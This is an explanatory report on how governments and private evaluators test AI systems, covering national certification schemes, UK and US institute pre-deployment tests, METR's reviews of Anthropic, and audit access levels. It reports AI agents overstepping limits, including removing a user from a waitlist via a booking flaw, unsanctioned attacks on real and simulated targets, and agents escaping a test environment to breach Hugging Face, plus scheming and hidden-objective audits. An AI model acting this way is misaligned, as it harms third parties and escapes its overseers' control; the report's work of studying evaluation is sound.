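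Together with the first accreditations, IMDA released a starter kit for testing AI agents. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) recounts one of the incidents that IMDA cited. A user in Australia asked an agent to book a gym class, and the agent found a weakness in the booking system and removed someone else from the waitlist. A tester who checked only whether the agent completed its task could have missed this. The kit therefore has testers examine which tools an agent used, what information it obtained and whether it stayed within its permissions.

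Singapore wants other countries to adopt its methods. In April 2026 it proposed an international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, on benchmarks and red teaming for generative AI. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* says the standard should make results easier to reproduce and compare. If it succeeds, a buyer would have some reason to expect similar figures from two accredited firms testing the same chatbot.

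### South Korea: support for certification

South Korea's AI Basic Act, a broad AI law that took effect in January 2026, does not make certification compulsory. The Korea Legislation Research Institute's official English title for Article 30 is "Support for verification and certification of AI safety and trustworthiness". The article lets the government assist organisations that voluntarily verify or certify AI. Under it, companies should try to obtain certification before they offer "high-impact" AI, and public bodies are to give certified products priority when they use such AI.

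High-impact AI means systems that can significantly affect life, safety or basic rights. The Act's list of these systems, in CSET's translation *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence*, includes those used to assess schoolchildren. Priority in public purchasing could give vendors a commercial reason to seek a certificate. Chambers' *Korea releases draft enforcement decree of the AI Framework Act* reports that the science ministry also intends to offer advice and money for certification and impact assessments. A subsidy makes audits affordable for small companies but does not by itself stop them from choosing a lenient certifier.

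Asia Business Daily's *Generative and High-Impact AI Must Be Clearly Labeled as 'AI'* describes a "30-day verification system" in the draft decree of November 2025. A company can ask the ministry whether its product counts as high-impact, and the ministry has 30 days to reply. This is not an audit, because the ministry decides only which legal category applies and does not test whether the product works. The procedure could still prevent some of the uncertainty that weakened New York's hiring law, although a company can choose not to ask.

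The Act imposes some duties directly. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* distinguishes high-performance systems, which need safety measures under Article 32, from high-impact ones, which come under Articles 33 to 35. A system can be both. The safety measures include identifying, assessing and reducing risks, so some assessment is compulsory for the most powerful models, though outside certification is not. The Act also provides for an AI Safety Research Institute, whose tasks include evaluation.

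Companies face no fine for lacking a certificate. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) lists other offences that can lead to a fine, such as refusing an inspection or disobeying a corrective order. The US International Trade Administration reports that the ministry is generally deferring investigations and fines for at least a year, except for serious harm such as a death or a human rights violation. The first months of the Act therefore provide almost no evidence about whether companies comply.

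### Japan and India: guidance without a general duty to test

Japan's AI Promotion Act, which parliament passed in May 2025, asks companies to cooperate with government policy but sets no fines and does not require them to have their AI tested. If AI infringes people's rights, the government can investigate and give guidance. Practical advice comes from voluntary guidelines for business and from the Japan AI Safety Institute, which the government set up in February 2024 within an information technology agency.

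Japan's AI Safety Institute advises testers and develops methods but does not license products. Its 2024 guide to evaluation covers ten topics, including toxic output, misinformation, fairness, privacy, security and robustness. A companion guide explains how to organise red teaming. A hospital could use these guides to draw up questions for a vendor, but the vendor could refuse to be tested. Japan also works on testing methods abroad. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, describes a joint exercise that Japan led with Singapore and Britain on how well models follow safety rules in different languages.

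India briefly moved towards state approval. In March 2024 its technology ministry issued an advisory telling companies to get government permission before offering "under-tested" or unreliable AI models to Indian users. After the industry protested, the ministry withdrew the requirement within about two weeks and asked companies to label these models instead. The ministry had not specified how much testing would be enough. China's standards committee published its detailed tests within days of the advisory, so Chinese companies knew what they had to submit.

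India's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 rely on existing laws and voluntary measures rather than a new AI law. They make the IndiaAI Safety Institute, announced in January 2025, responsible for researching risks, developing tests and helping to draft standards. The institute is a network of universities and other partners, and has no power to keep a product off the market. The government has also funded research on tools for auditing algorithms. A 2023 standard from the telecommunications ministry's engineering centre gives companies a voluntary procedure for testing fairness, in which they assess the risk of bias, choose measures and thresholds, and then test the system against them.

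### Who tests, who pays and what follows

The five countries differ most in what happens to a company that does not test its system or gets a bad result:

| Country | Is testing compulsory? | Who tests and pays | What is public | What failure can lead to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Yes, for public generative AI services that could influence opinion | The provider tests, or hires an agency | Names and numbers of filed services | The regulator can decline to complete the filing |
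| Singapore | No | The deployer hires a tester | Accredited firms and sandbox case studies | The deployer decides |
| South Korea | Certification is voluntary; the most powerful models need a risk assessment | The company, with planned state support for certification | The use of AI, which companies must disclose to users | Loss of priority in public purchasing; fines only for other breaches |
| Japan | No general duty | The company, if it chooses | Official guides to testing | Government guidance if AI infringes rights |
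| India | No general duty | The company, if it chooses | Official guidelines and standards | Action under existing laws |

Of the five countries, only China can block a chatbot's launch because of a general test of its content. Its system covers services whose makers would never volunteer for an audit, which is a clear advantage over Singapore's. But the Chinese standard is for services offered to the public, so it would not normally apply to a triage tool that only hospital staff use. The Singapore pilot tested software used by hospitals, banks and other organisations, where a wrong answer can do harm even if no member of the public sees the chatbot.

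Neither approach has produced public figures on how much safer the tested systems became. China could publish scores for each of the 31 risks and order back-checks like Gujarat's, using new questions. Singapore could ask sandbox participants to report error rates before and after testing, even if the companies weren't named. This would demand less of them than compulsory testing, and it would help a hospital decide whether an accredited tester was worth the price.

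## 2023–2026: government institutes test frontier models

Britain and the United States set up public institutes to test the most capable AI models, whereas Singapore's pilot tested applications that companies build with language models. Both institutes were announced in November 2023, around the time of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. Companies were releasing stronger models every few months, and governments had little evidence of what those models could do beyond the developers' own claims. Some of the governments' biggest worries, such as whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, also involve classified knowledge that few private auditors are allowed to see.

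Both institutes changed their names and missions in 2025. In February, Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute (AISI). Ministers told it to focus on threats such as weapons, cyber attacks and serious crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. In June the American institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its new tasks included acting as industry's main contact in government, assessing foreign AI systems and opposing foreign rules that burden American companies. By November 2026 it had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Neither institute can license a model or block its release.

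### How a pre-deployment test works

Developers hand over unreleased models voluntarily, so testing starts with an agreement. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American institute access to major new models before and after release. An agreement must also protect the developer. The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, lists confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and the risk of insiders leaking material among the matters to cover.

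Next, the testers get access to the model, often with its safeguards switched off, so they can measure what it could do for someone who bypassed the safeguards or stole the model.

The institutes then choose risk areas, usually hacking, biology and chemistry, the ability to carry out AI research, and the strength of the safeguards. Private firms supply some of the tests. In October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, a set of chemistry tasks meant to help government agencies judge a model's risk, as FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports.

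To test a model's hacking ability, evaluators often use a cyber range, a simulated network that the model has to break into. One British range, "The Last Ones", copies a small company's network, with about 20 machines and an attack path of 32 steps. A human expert would need an estimated 20 hours to complete it. That estimate and the scores of earlier models on the same range give evaluators baselines for interpreting a result such as "step 17".

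The testers report their findings to the developer, who can then fix any flaws. OpenAI said in September 2025 that the American centre had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with another technique could take control of that computer about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the centre's report. Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reports that the US government worked with Anthropic in June 2026 to strengthen the security of two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, before they returned to the market.

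The public sees only part of this work. An institute may publish a full paper, a short summary or nothing.

### From 40 puzzles to a defended network

In December 2024 the British and American institutes published an early joint pre-deployment test of OpenAI's model o1, covering hacking, biology, and software and AI development. o1 solved 45 per cent of 40 public hacking challenges, and the best earlier model solved 35 per cent. The difference was four challenges, too few to establish much about how far o1 had advanced.

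In July 2026 the two institutes tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot had already put it online but had not yet released its weights, the files that let anyone run and modify a model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests. In one, the institutes gave the model 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser, and measured how far it got towards exploiting each. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open-weight model at hacking. It never reached the most serious stage, in which an attacker can run any code on the target, while the best models reached it on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

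On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from below 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

The institutes also score models on a common scale, using the tasks each model solves and how hard those tasks are. A gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, which would raise a 50 per cent chance to about 91 per cent. Kimi K3's score is less certain than other models' because it is based on the browser test alone.

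In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. AISI then built harder ranges with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on computer security. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

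Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the model succeeded in all 12 attempts, the quickest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. If its true success rate were below 78 per cent, it would succeed 12 times in a row about one time in 20 at most. But a setup error gave the model a head start, no security team was watching the network, and AISI had disabled the model's safeguards. The result is strong evidence of a jump in ability since April, but much weaker evidence of what a criminal could do with the public version against a company that monitors its systems.

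AISI also tests whether models act without permission. In several incidents in 2026, AI systems that had been told only to complete a hacking test attacked real outside targets. AISI's list of these incidents includes one from its own incident report. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI gave it hacking tests in which other language models simulated the outside world, so the model could not cause real damage. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model carried out unauthorised attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. Such simulations can rank models, but they cannot establish how often a model would attack a real target.

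### What the American centre publishes

Several of the American centre's recent public evaluations concern Chinese models. In 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. It tested DeepSeek V4 in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind the best American models overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. AISI found a narrower gap of four to seven months between leading open-weight models and closed ones on hacking alone.

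These comparisons help companies choose a model, but the government also uses them to promote American products. When NIST announced the 2025 results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they made clear "that American AI dominates". The methods may still be sound, and publication lets outsiders check some of them because many of the benchmarks are public.

The centre has since published less. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials told the centre to pause public reports while agencies carried out the June 2026 executive order. The Kimi K3 assessment still appeared in July, but by November the centre had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Officials had also asked its staff to report informally to a White House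 office.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, had asked the White House in June to let the centre resume publishing its research. In his letter, reproduced in his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), he argued that the centre's findings help other researchers and warn businesses about unsafe Chinese models. He also supported a role for the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign intelligence and protects government systems.

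### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump repealed many of his predecessor's AI rules when he returned to office. His administration began work on a new order after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model could find weaknesses in much of the world's software. He refused to sign one version in May because he feared it would slow American companies, and signed another on 2 June (Newsday, 2026).

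The order requires the NSA, the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to build a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The three agencies also set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and the NSA's director decides which models cross it after consulting other officials. CAISI has no named role, although the agencies must consult its parent body.

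Under the order, a developer can ask whether its model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". These are organisations, such as operators of critical infrastructure, that the government helps to choose and that get the model early so they can repair their own systems. Press reports often describe the period instead as 30 days before public release.

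All of this is voluntary. The order states that it does not authorise any compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

The agencies finished the framework on schedule by 1 August. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the official who announced this did not immediately say what the tests would measure or how the government would report results. The White House briefed companies on 4 August but did not publish the framework. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) reports that it applies only to closed models. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, an ability that the government finds in a closed model could be freely available within about half a year.

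### Which developers have taken part

No public list of participants exists. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic attended the August briefing, but attending did not commit them to anything. There is better evidence of participation for particular models, and some of it predates the finished framework.

Google said in July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. At the administration's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted, according to Quartz (2026). A White House official told Quartz that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies".

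Anthropic had less choice than OpenAI. Gold reports in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* that the administration placed an export control order on Anthropic, which then withdrew its latest Mythos and Fable models. OpenAI received its request after that, and may not have felt free to refuse because it had just seen a competitor lose its main products.

In September the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until American officials had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, quotes a senior US official who called this the policy for "every new frontier model". If that is the policy, both companies have regularly given models to the US government, whether or not they formally joined the framework.

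### The argument over secrecy

There is a good security reason to classify the tests. Hickok (2026) criticises the order in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, but accepts that secrecy prevents adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. Developers could also train a model on published tasks and raise its score without changing its real ability. If the threshold were published, they might aim for a score just below it. Something similar may have happened in Gujarat, where auditors reported a suspicious number of pollution readings just under the legal limit.

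These reasons for secrecy apply to test questions and perhaps to the threshold, but not to how a company enters the process, how long a review lasts or how a company can contest a decision. In September, 28 organisations, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the liberal Center for American Progress, asked the president to publish the framework. In their letter, released by ARI (2026), they accept that some parts may have to stay secret but warn that sharing the document only with the largest companies puts smaller ones at a disadvantage. Semafor had raised a similar problem in August, noting that a company nobody had briefed would have to decide whether to join without knowing the terms.

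Hickok also objects that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the NSA's double role, in which the agency helps set the standard and its director makes the final decision on which models meet it. The director must consult other officials, but nobody outside the government checks the standard or the decision.

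After a freedom-of-information lawsuit, the Trump administration reached an agreement in September with the non-profit Protect Democracy Project, but later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. China, by contrast, publishes the pass marks for its chatbot tests, but not the scores.

### What a country needs to test models itself

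Most countries have no equivalent of AISI. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) ask what these countries would need to evaluate AI independently. They separate authority over the design of a test (who decides what counts as harm and how to score it) from authority over the resources it needs (computers, data, money and access to models). An evaluator that lacks either depends on others. To be independent, it must also be able to publish freely, repeat its tests and keep working after a project's funding ends.

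Adan and colleagues assessed the independence of 12 African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. Only two reached a high degree of independence, and in both the African team controlled the design and the resources. Teams that controlled only the design never got beyond partial independence. The link between controlling resources and independence is partly true by definition, since Adan and colleagues count the ability to run tests as part of independence. The sample is also small.

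They also examined three joint tests by an international network of ten government institutes. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the pilot in November 2024, and two larger exercises followed in 2025. In each, the institutes that led the work also ran the models. Kenya annotated and analysed answers in Kiswahili in the second exercise. In the third, it designed new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but the lead institutes ran them and scored the answers with their own tools. There is no record of Canada, a rich country, running models either, so money does not fully explain the division of work. The automated scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India had no institute in the exercise, and Kenya, which could have spotted errors in Kiswahili, had little control over the scoring.

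Model access is probably the hardest requirement for a small country to meet. None of the African projects could inspect the internals of a proprietary model or test a model before its release, so their findings came too late to affect a launch. Developers have little commercial reason to give dozens of governments an unreleased model with its safeguards off, and each extra copy adds to the risk of theft.

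Computing power may matter less than people expect for running tests. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest attack on Zero Energy cost about $50, and one of the African teams needed only about 20 hours of processor time for part of its work. A Spanish-led study of ultrasound scans from five African countries ran on a single consumer graphics card, but the African hospitals, which supplied images and did none of the analysis, lacked expertise and a say in the design.

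Staff are harder to replace, because someone has to build networks like Zero Energy, notice setup errors and keep making harder tests as models improve. Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but no documented computing resources of its own.

A national institute also needs legal standing, which Adan and colleagues leave outside their framework. Without a right to demand access, the institute depends on the developer's goodwill. Researchers who probe a model without permission risk losing their accounts or facing legal threats.

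Smaller countries could share much of this by jointly paying for computers and test networks, hiring specialists and negotiating with developers. The EU has gone furthest, because its AI Office can demand access to a general-purpose model on behalf of 27 countries. Each country should still make some decisions itself, though. Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant in a joint test get direct access to the model, lead at least one part and be free to publish. Kenya could then test for a particular kind of mobile-phone fraud without having to persuade Singapore or Britain that the test was worthwhile.

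### State testers compared with private auditors

Brundage and colleagues doubted that most states could hire enough experts to audit frontier AI. AISI is a counterexample, since its staff, with the NCSC's help, built a test that few private firms could have designed. Staff losses in the United States support their doubt. CISA, one of the three agencies behind the classified tests, has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials under the Trump administration, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute.

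Governments have a clear advantage when a test requires secrets about weapons or unpatched software. They can also directly warn the people who defend a country's networks. They are less suited to telling customers about ordinary faults, and a hospital would learn almost nothing from these tests about how often its triage tool misses an emergency.

A state tester does not need a developer's fees, so it avoids the conflict of interest that made Gujarat's auditors unreliable, but it may still need the developer's cooperation. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released the model in September 2026 without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute. The White House made its request about British testing the same month. AISI still tested GPT-6 Astra before release, but the institute's access depends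 on two American companies and a foreign government.

Governments can also put pressure on their own testers. A US government that wants American AI companies to beat Chinese ones has a reason to publicise the faults of Chinese models and keep quiet about those of American models. Private auditors with several clients may find it easier to publish faults in American models, if their contracts allow it.

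Neither AISI nor a private auditor can stop a release. The US government can in practice, and it did so with Anthropic's models by using export controls rather than the voluntary process. This power can prevent harm that a published report would only describe, but it is easy to abuse when the threshold is secret. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute warned that the government could use the order against companies it is in disputes with, and named Anthropic, which was then in a legal dispute with the Pentagon.

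As a partial remedy, the Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centres assess the classified standards, while the agencies keep the final decision. The centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they take no money from AI developers. But they work under contract to the defence establishment that includes the NSA, so they would be better placed to catch its technical mistakes than to resist political pressure.

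## 2023–2026: private evaluators of frontier models and the access they get

Private organisations, many of them non-profits, test some of the same frontier models as the government institutes. They have no legal power over developers and usually no access to classified information, but some can publish more than a security agency would. What they can find out depends largely on what each developer lets them see.

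### The evaluators and their funders

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit in Berkeley, California. It began inside another non-profit, the Alignment Research Center, and became independent in late 2023, according to METR's *Updates*. It measures what AI systems can do without human help, especially how far they could automate AI research and so speed up their own improvement. METR has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

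Other evaluators specialise in other questions. Apollo Research, in London, tests for scheming, in which a model hides its real aims from the people supervising it. SecureBio works on biological risks. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, studies how models behave, and Epoch AI runs benchmarks, including a set of hard mathematics problems. Consultancies also evaluate AI systems. Accenture is one of Anthropic's evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), and the defence contractor Booz Allen tests AI systems for its clients.

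The non-profits rely mostly on donations. METR accepts no money from AI companies and no gifts from employees of frontier developers. Its funders include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and Britain's AI Security Institute, and it has a small contract with the EU's AI Office. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. The largest gift listed in Epoch AI's *Funders* is $22.7 million from the foundation Coefficient Giving in October 2026.

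Donations spare these evaluators the worst of the conflict of interest that arises when a company pays its own auditor, but METR still depends on developers for access to unreleased models and for large amounts of free computing on their systems. Donors also influence which tests happen. Those who fear a catastrophe fund tests of catastrophic risks, but few of them would pay to test whether a language model in a hospital's triage tool gives sound advice about chest pain.

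### What each grade of access can establish

| Access | What an evaluator can learn | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Public queries | How the product answers ordinary users | What the model could do without its safeguards |
| Extended queries, with reasoning visible or safeguards off | What the model can do, and some of how it goes about it | Whether it has abilities or habits that no test has triggered |
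| Model internals | Whether training removed a dangerous ability or only hid it, and whether internal activity fits the answer | How the company uses and protects the model |
| Training records, internal tests and staff | How the company built the model, what it knew and how it decided | Whether the company has left something out |

An evaluator that can only ask a model questions will find common faults but may miss rare ones. If a model gives dangerous advice in one of every 100,000 conversations, an evaluator that holds 10,000 random conversations has only about a one-in-ten chance of seeing it. For a 95 per cent chance, it would need about 300,000 conversations. Even that many may not reveal a fault that appears only after an unusual phrase nobody thinks to try.

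In *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued that auditors need white-box access, meaning access to a model's internals. With it, an auditor can calculate which inputs are most likely to make the model fail instead of guessing, and can briefly retrain the model to see whether a dangerous ability comes back. They also wanted auditors to see documents, code, training data and the developer's own test results.

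*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites a contest between audit teams in which researchers gave a model a hidden objective. A team with the model's weights and training data discovered the objective, but a team that could only query the model did not.

Access to staff can matter as much as access to the model. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none, and argued that auditors primarily need to talk to staff.

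In 2026, outside researchers investigated OpenAI after its agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, this was the only outside investigation, and it consisted of three researchers who spent six days in OpenAI's offices. They could address only seven questions agreed in advance. They could learn from OpenAI's records and staff, but they could not query the main model involved, so they could not test for themselves whether it would do the same again.

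### Can more queries replace deeper access?

Developers resist white-box access because it could expose trade secrets. Goyal and colleagues therefore tested whether auditors could make up for limited access with more queries or more computing power. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to do the auditor's job, and varied the probes' access to the model, the number of queries and the size of the probe. If two combinations of these gave equally accurate audits, an auditor could substitute one resource for another.

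How much deeper access helped depended on the task. In a fairness audit, the probe estimated how far a model's average predictions differed between two groups, much as New York's impact ratio compares selection rates. The researchers used 1,650 small models they had trained on artificial data. More queries and larger probes improved the estimates more than deeper access did.

Access to the model's internal layers was decisive when the developer might cheat. In this test, the developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. A hiring-software vendor could do this by returning a similar man's score whenever an auditor submitted a woman's application. Each answer would look plausible, and more queries would produce more false answers. Probes of the internal layers were much better able to detect the mismatch.

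The lie-detection experiments used four large language models. Access to one internal layer improved detection considerably, while more queries and larger probes improved it modestly. For kinds of lies absent from the probes' training data, deeper access did not always help, but larger probes did.

A developer that refuses to open its model could therefore reasonably offer a fairness auditor more queries instead, but extra queries would be a poor substitute in an audit meant to catch deception by the developer. The exact trade-offs may not hold for frontier models, because most of the audited models were tiny and the researchers knew the right answers, which a real auditor does not. A better-designed probe might also achieve more with the same resources.

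### METR reviews an Anthropic risk report

Anthropic publishes reports on whether its models could contribute to a catastrophe. In February 2026, it argued that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing one by automating research and development. It treated the model's ability to do AI research as an early indicator of its ability in other dangerous fields, and argued that the model could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Most of its tests of AI research ability had become too easy to be informative, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

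METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes how METR examined the section's argument. Anthropic gave a small METR team the survey questions, an internal review and some results from its monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up its research. For an earlier review, Anthropic had supplied five passages missing from the public report and answered more than two dozen questions. METR also had its own tests of the model.

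The survey was weak evidence. Employees judged whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the tools around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest answer they could give was "Unlikely", which meant any chance below 50 per cent. An employee who thought the chance was 45 per cent and one who thought it was 0.1 per cent would have chosen the same answer, so even a unanimous "Unlikely" could not show that the risk was very low.

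Five of the 16 employees initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR found that one of the five had never directly answered the question. It also warned that employees may feel pressured to reassure the company when it follows up only on worrying answers. METR saw no sign of strong pressure but had received only summaries of these conversations.

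Anthropic had argued only that its model could not fully automate research. METR also made the more basic objection that progress could still become dangerously fast if AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the overall direction.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field. METR wrote in its summary (2026) that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the original report alone. This matters because a company can reach the right conclusion by a method that will fail next time. But evidence from months of public use isn't available before a release, when a warning would be most useful.

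The review was also narrow. METR did not review the sections on chemical and biological weapons or assess whether Anthropic was right to keep its other evidence private. METR started work on 6 March and published on 8 May. Its conclusion did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April and which was by then the company's most capable model.

Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's review but did not, and it removed nothing. METR published the original review together with a second version that took into account the corrections it expected Anthropic to make, including to the miscounted answer.

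### From a veto to redactions

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that they received company equipment and desks. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) adds that Anthropic could no longer veto what they published but could still require some redactions.

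The terms of METR's work with this one company varied a great deal during the year:

| Published | Subject | What METR received | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Automated research, February report | Private supplement and answers to questions | Could veto or redact; did neither |
| September | Claude Mythos 5.1 before release | Test scores, a questionnaire, an interview and 10 working days of queries | Could review and edit; METR approved the final text |
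| October | Misaligned models, August report | The internal version of the report | Could veto or redact; did neither |
| November | AI's effect on the speed of Anthropic's research | Extensive internal data and staff interviews | Could redact non-public information; removed most of the key evidence |

The October review came out after the new arrangement began but was done under the old terms. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call the review relatively lightweight because they had only the company's own report.

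The November assessment went much deeper. METR's list of what it saw, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, includes data on training and computing, the scores of unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

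The access also let METR compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In August the company said publicly that the speed-up from AI was significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic privately put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better.

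The difference mattered because Anthropic had set itself an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to state its main conclusions and to disclose that redactions had affected the evidence for them. It also published a table of which important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is more candid than leaving out evidence without saying so, but another evaluator could not repeat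 the analysis from the public version.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said the company is not allowed to redact a finding just because it is unfavourable. Chiodo objects to any right to redact, and the legal scholar Lilian Edwards told Krywko that decisions about redactions will be political and commercial. Some secrecy is hard to avoid if a report contains details that would help competitors or attackers. An arbitrator whom neither side could dismiss might settle disputed redactions, but would need the same access as the evaluator and much of the same expertise.

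### Protecting secrets and protecting testers

Developers will share more information with an evaluator if they trust it to keep that information safe. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. This limits leaks but also means fewer colleagues can check the work.

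Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of an audit team see the most sensitive material, at the company's offices and under a strict confidentiality agreement. If material is too sensitive even for that, an AI system could analyse or summarise it for the auditor, who would then have to trust the system and whoever controlled it. Secure enclaves like those AISI has piloted are another option.

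An evaluator that holds several developers' secrets is an attractive target for attackers. In 2026 attackers stole a key that gave METR access to public models, and later probed its public systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive in either incident.

Testers who have no agreement with a developer need protection because most companies forbid users to attack their models. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, proposed that developers promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test in good faith and report faults responsibly. The main argument for putting this protection into law is that companies can withdraw a voluntary promise.

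Brundage and colleagues want both developers and legislators to create safe harbours, but only for auditors who follow established good practice. They also want to avoid a liability gap, in which someone is harmed and nobody is held responsible. For example, a researcher who privately reports a way to make a model write malicious software should be protected from lawsuits, but not one who uses that software on a working hospital network. A safe harbour would not give outsiders more than the black-box access they already have.

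### Four levels of assurance

An auditor can reach the same positive conclusion after a week of queries or after a long examination of the whole company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much an auditor has accepted without checking.

At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. The auditor might have to assume, for instance, that the tested model is the one customers will use and that the company has handed over all its relevant test results. Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-1 the best of current practice and recommend it as a minimum for frontier AI.

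An AAL-2 auditor sees more non-public information than an AAL-1 auditor, relies less on the company's statements and examines risks across the organisation, including how it makes decisions and protects its models. The paper recommends AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. METR's review of the February risk report fits AAL-1 better, because METR mostly examined an argument that Anthropic had written. The November assessment had some features of AAL-2 but concentrated on a single question, the speed of AI research.

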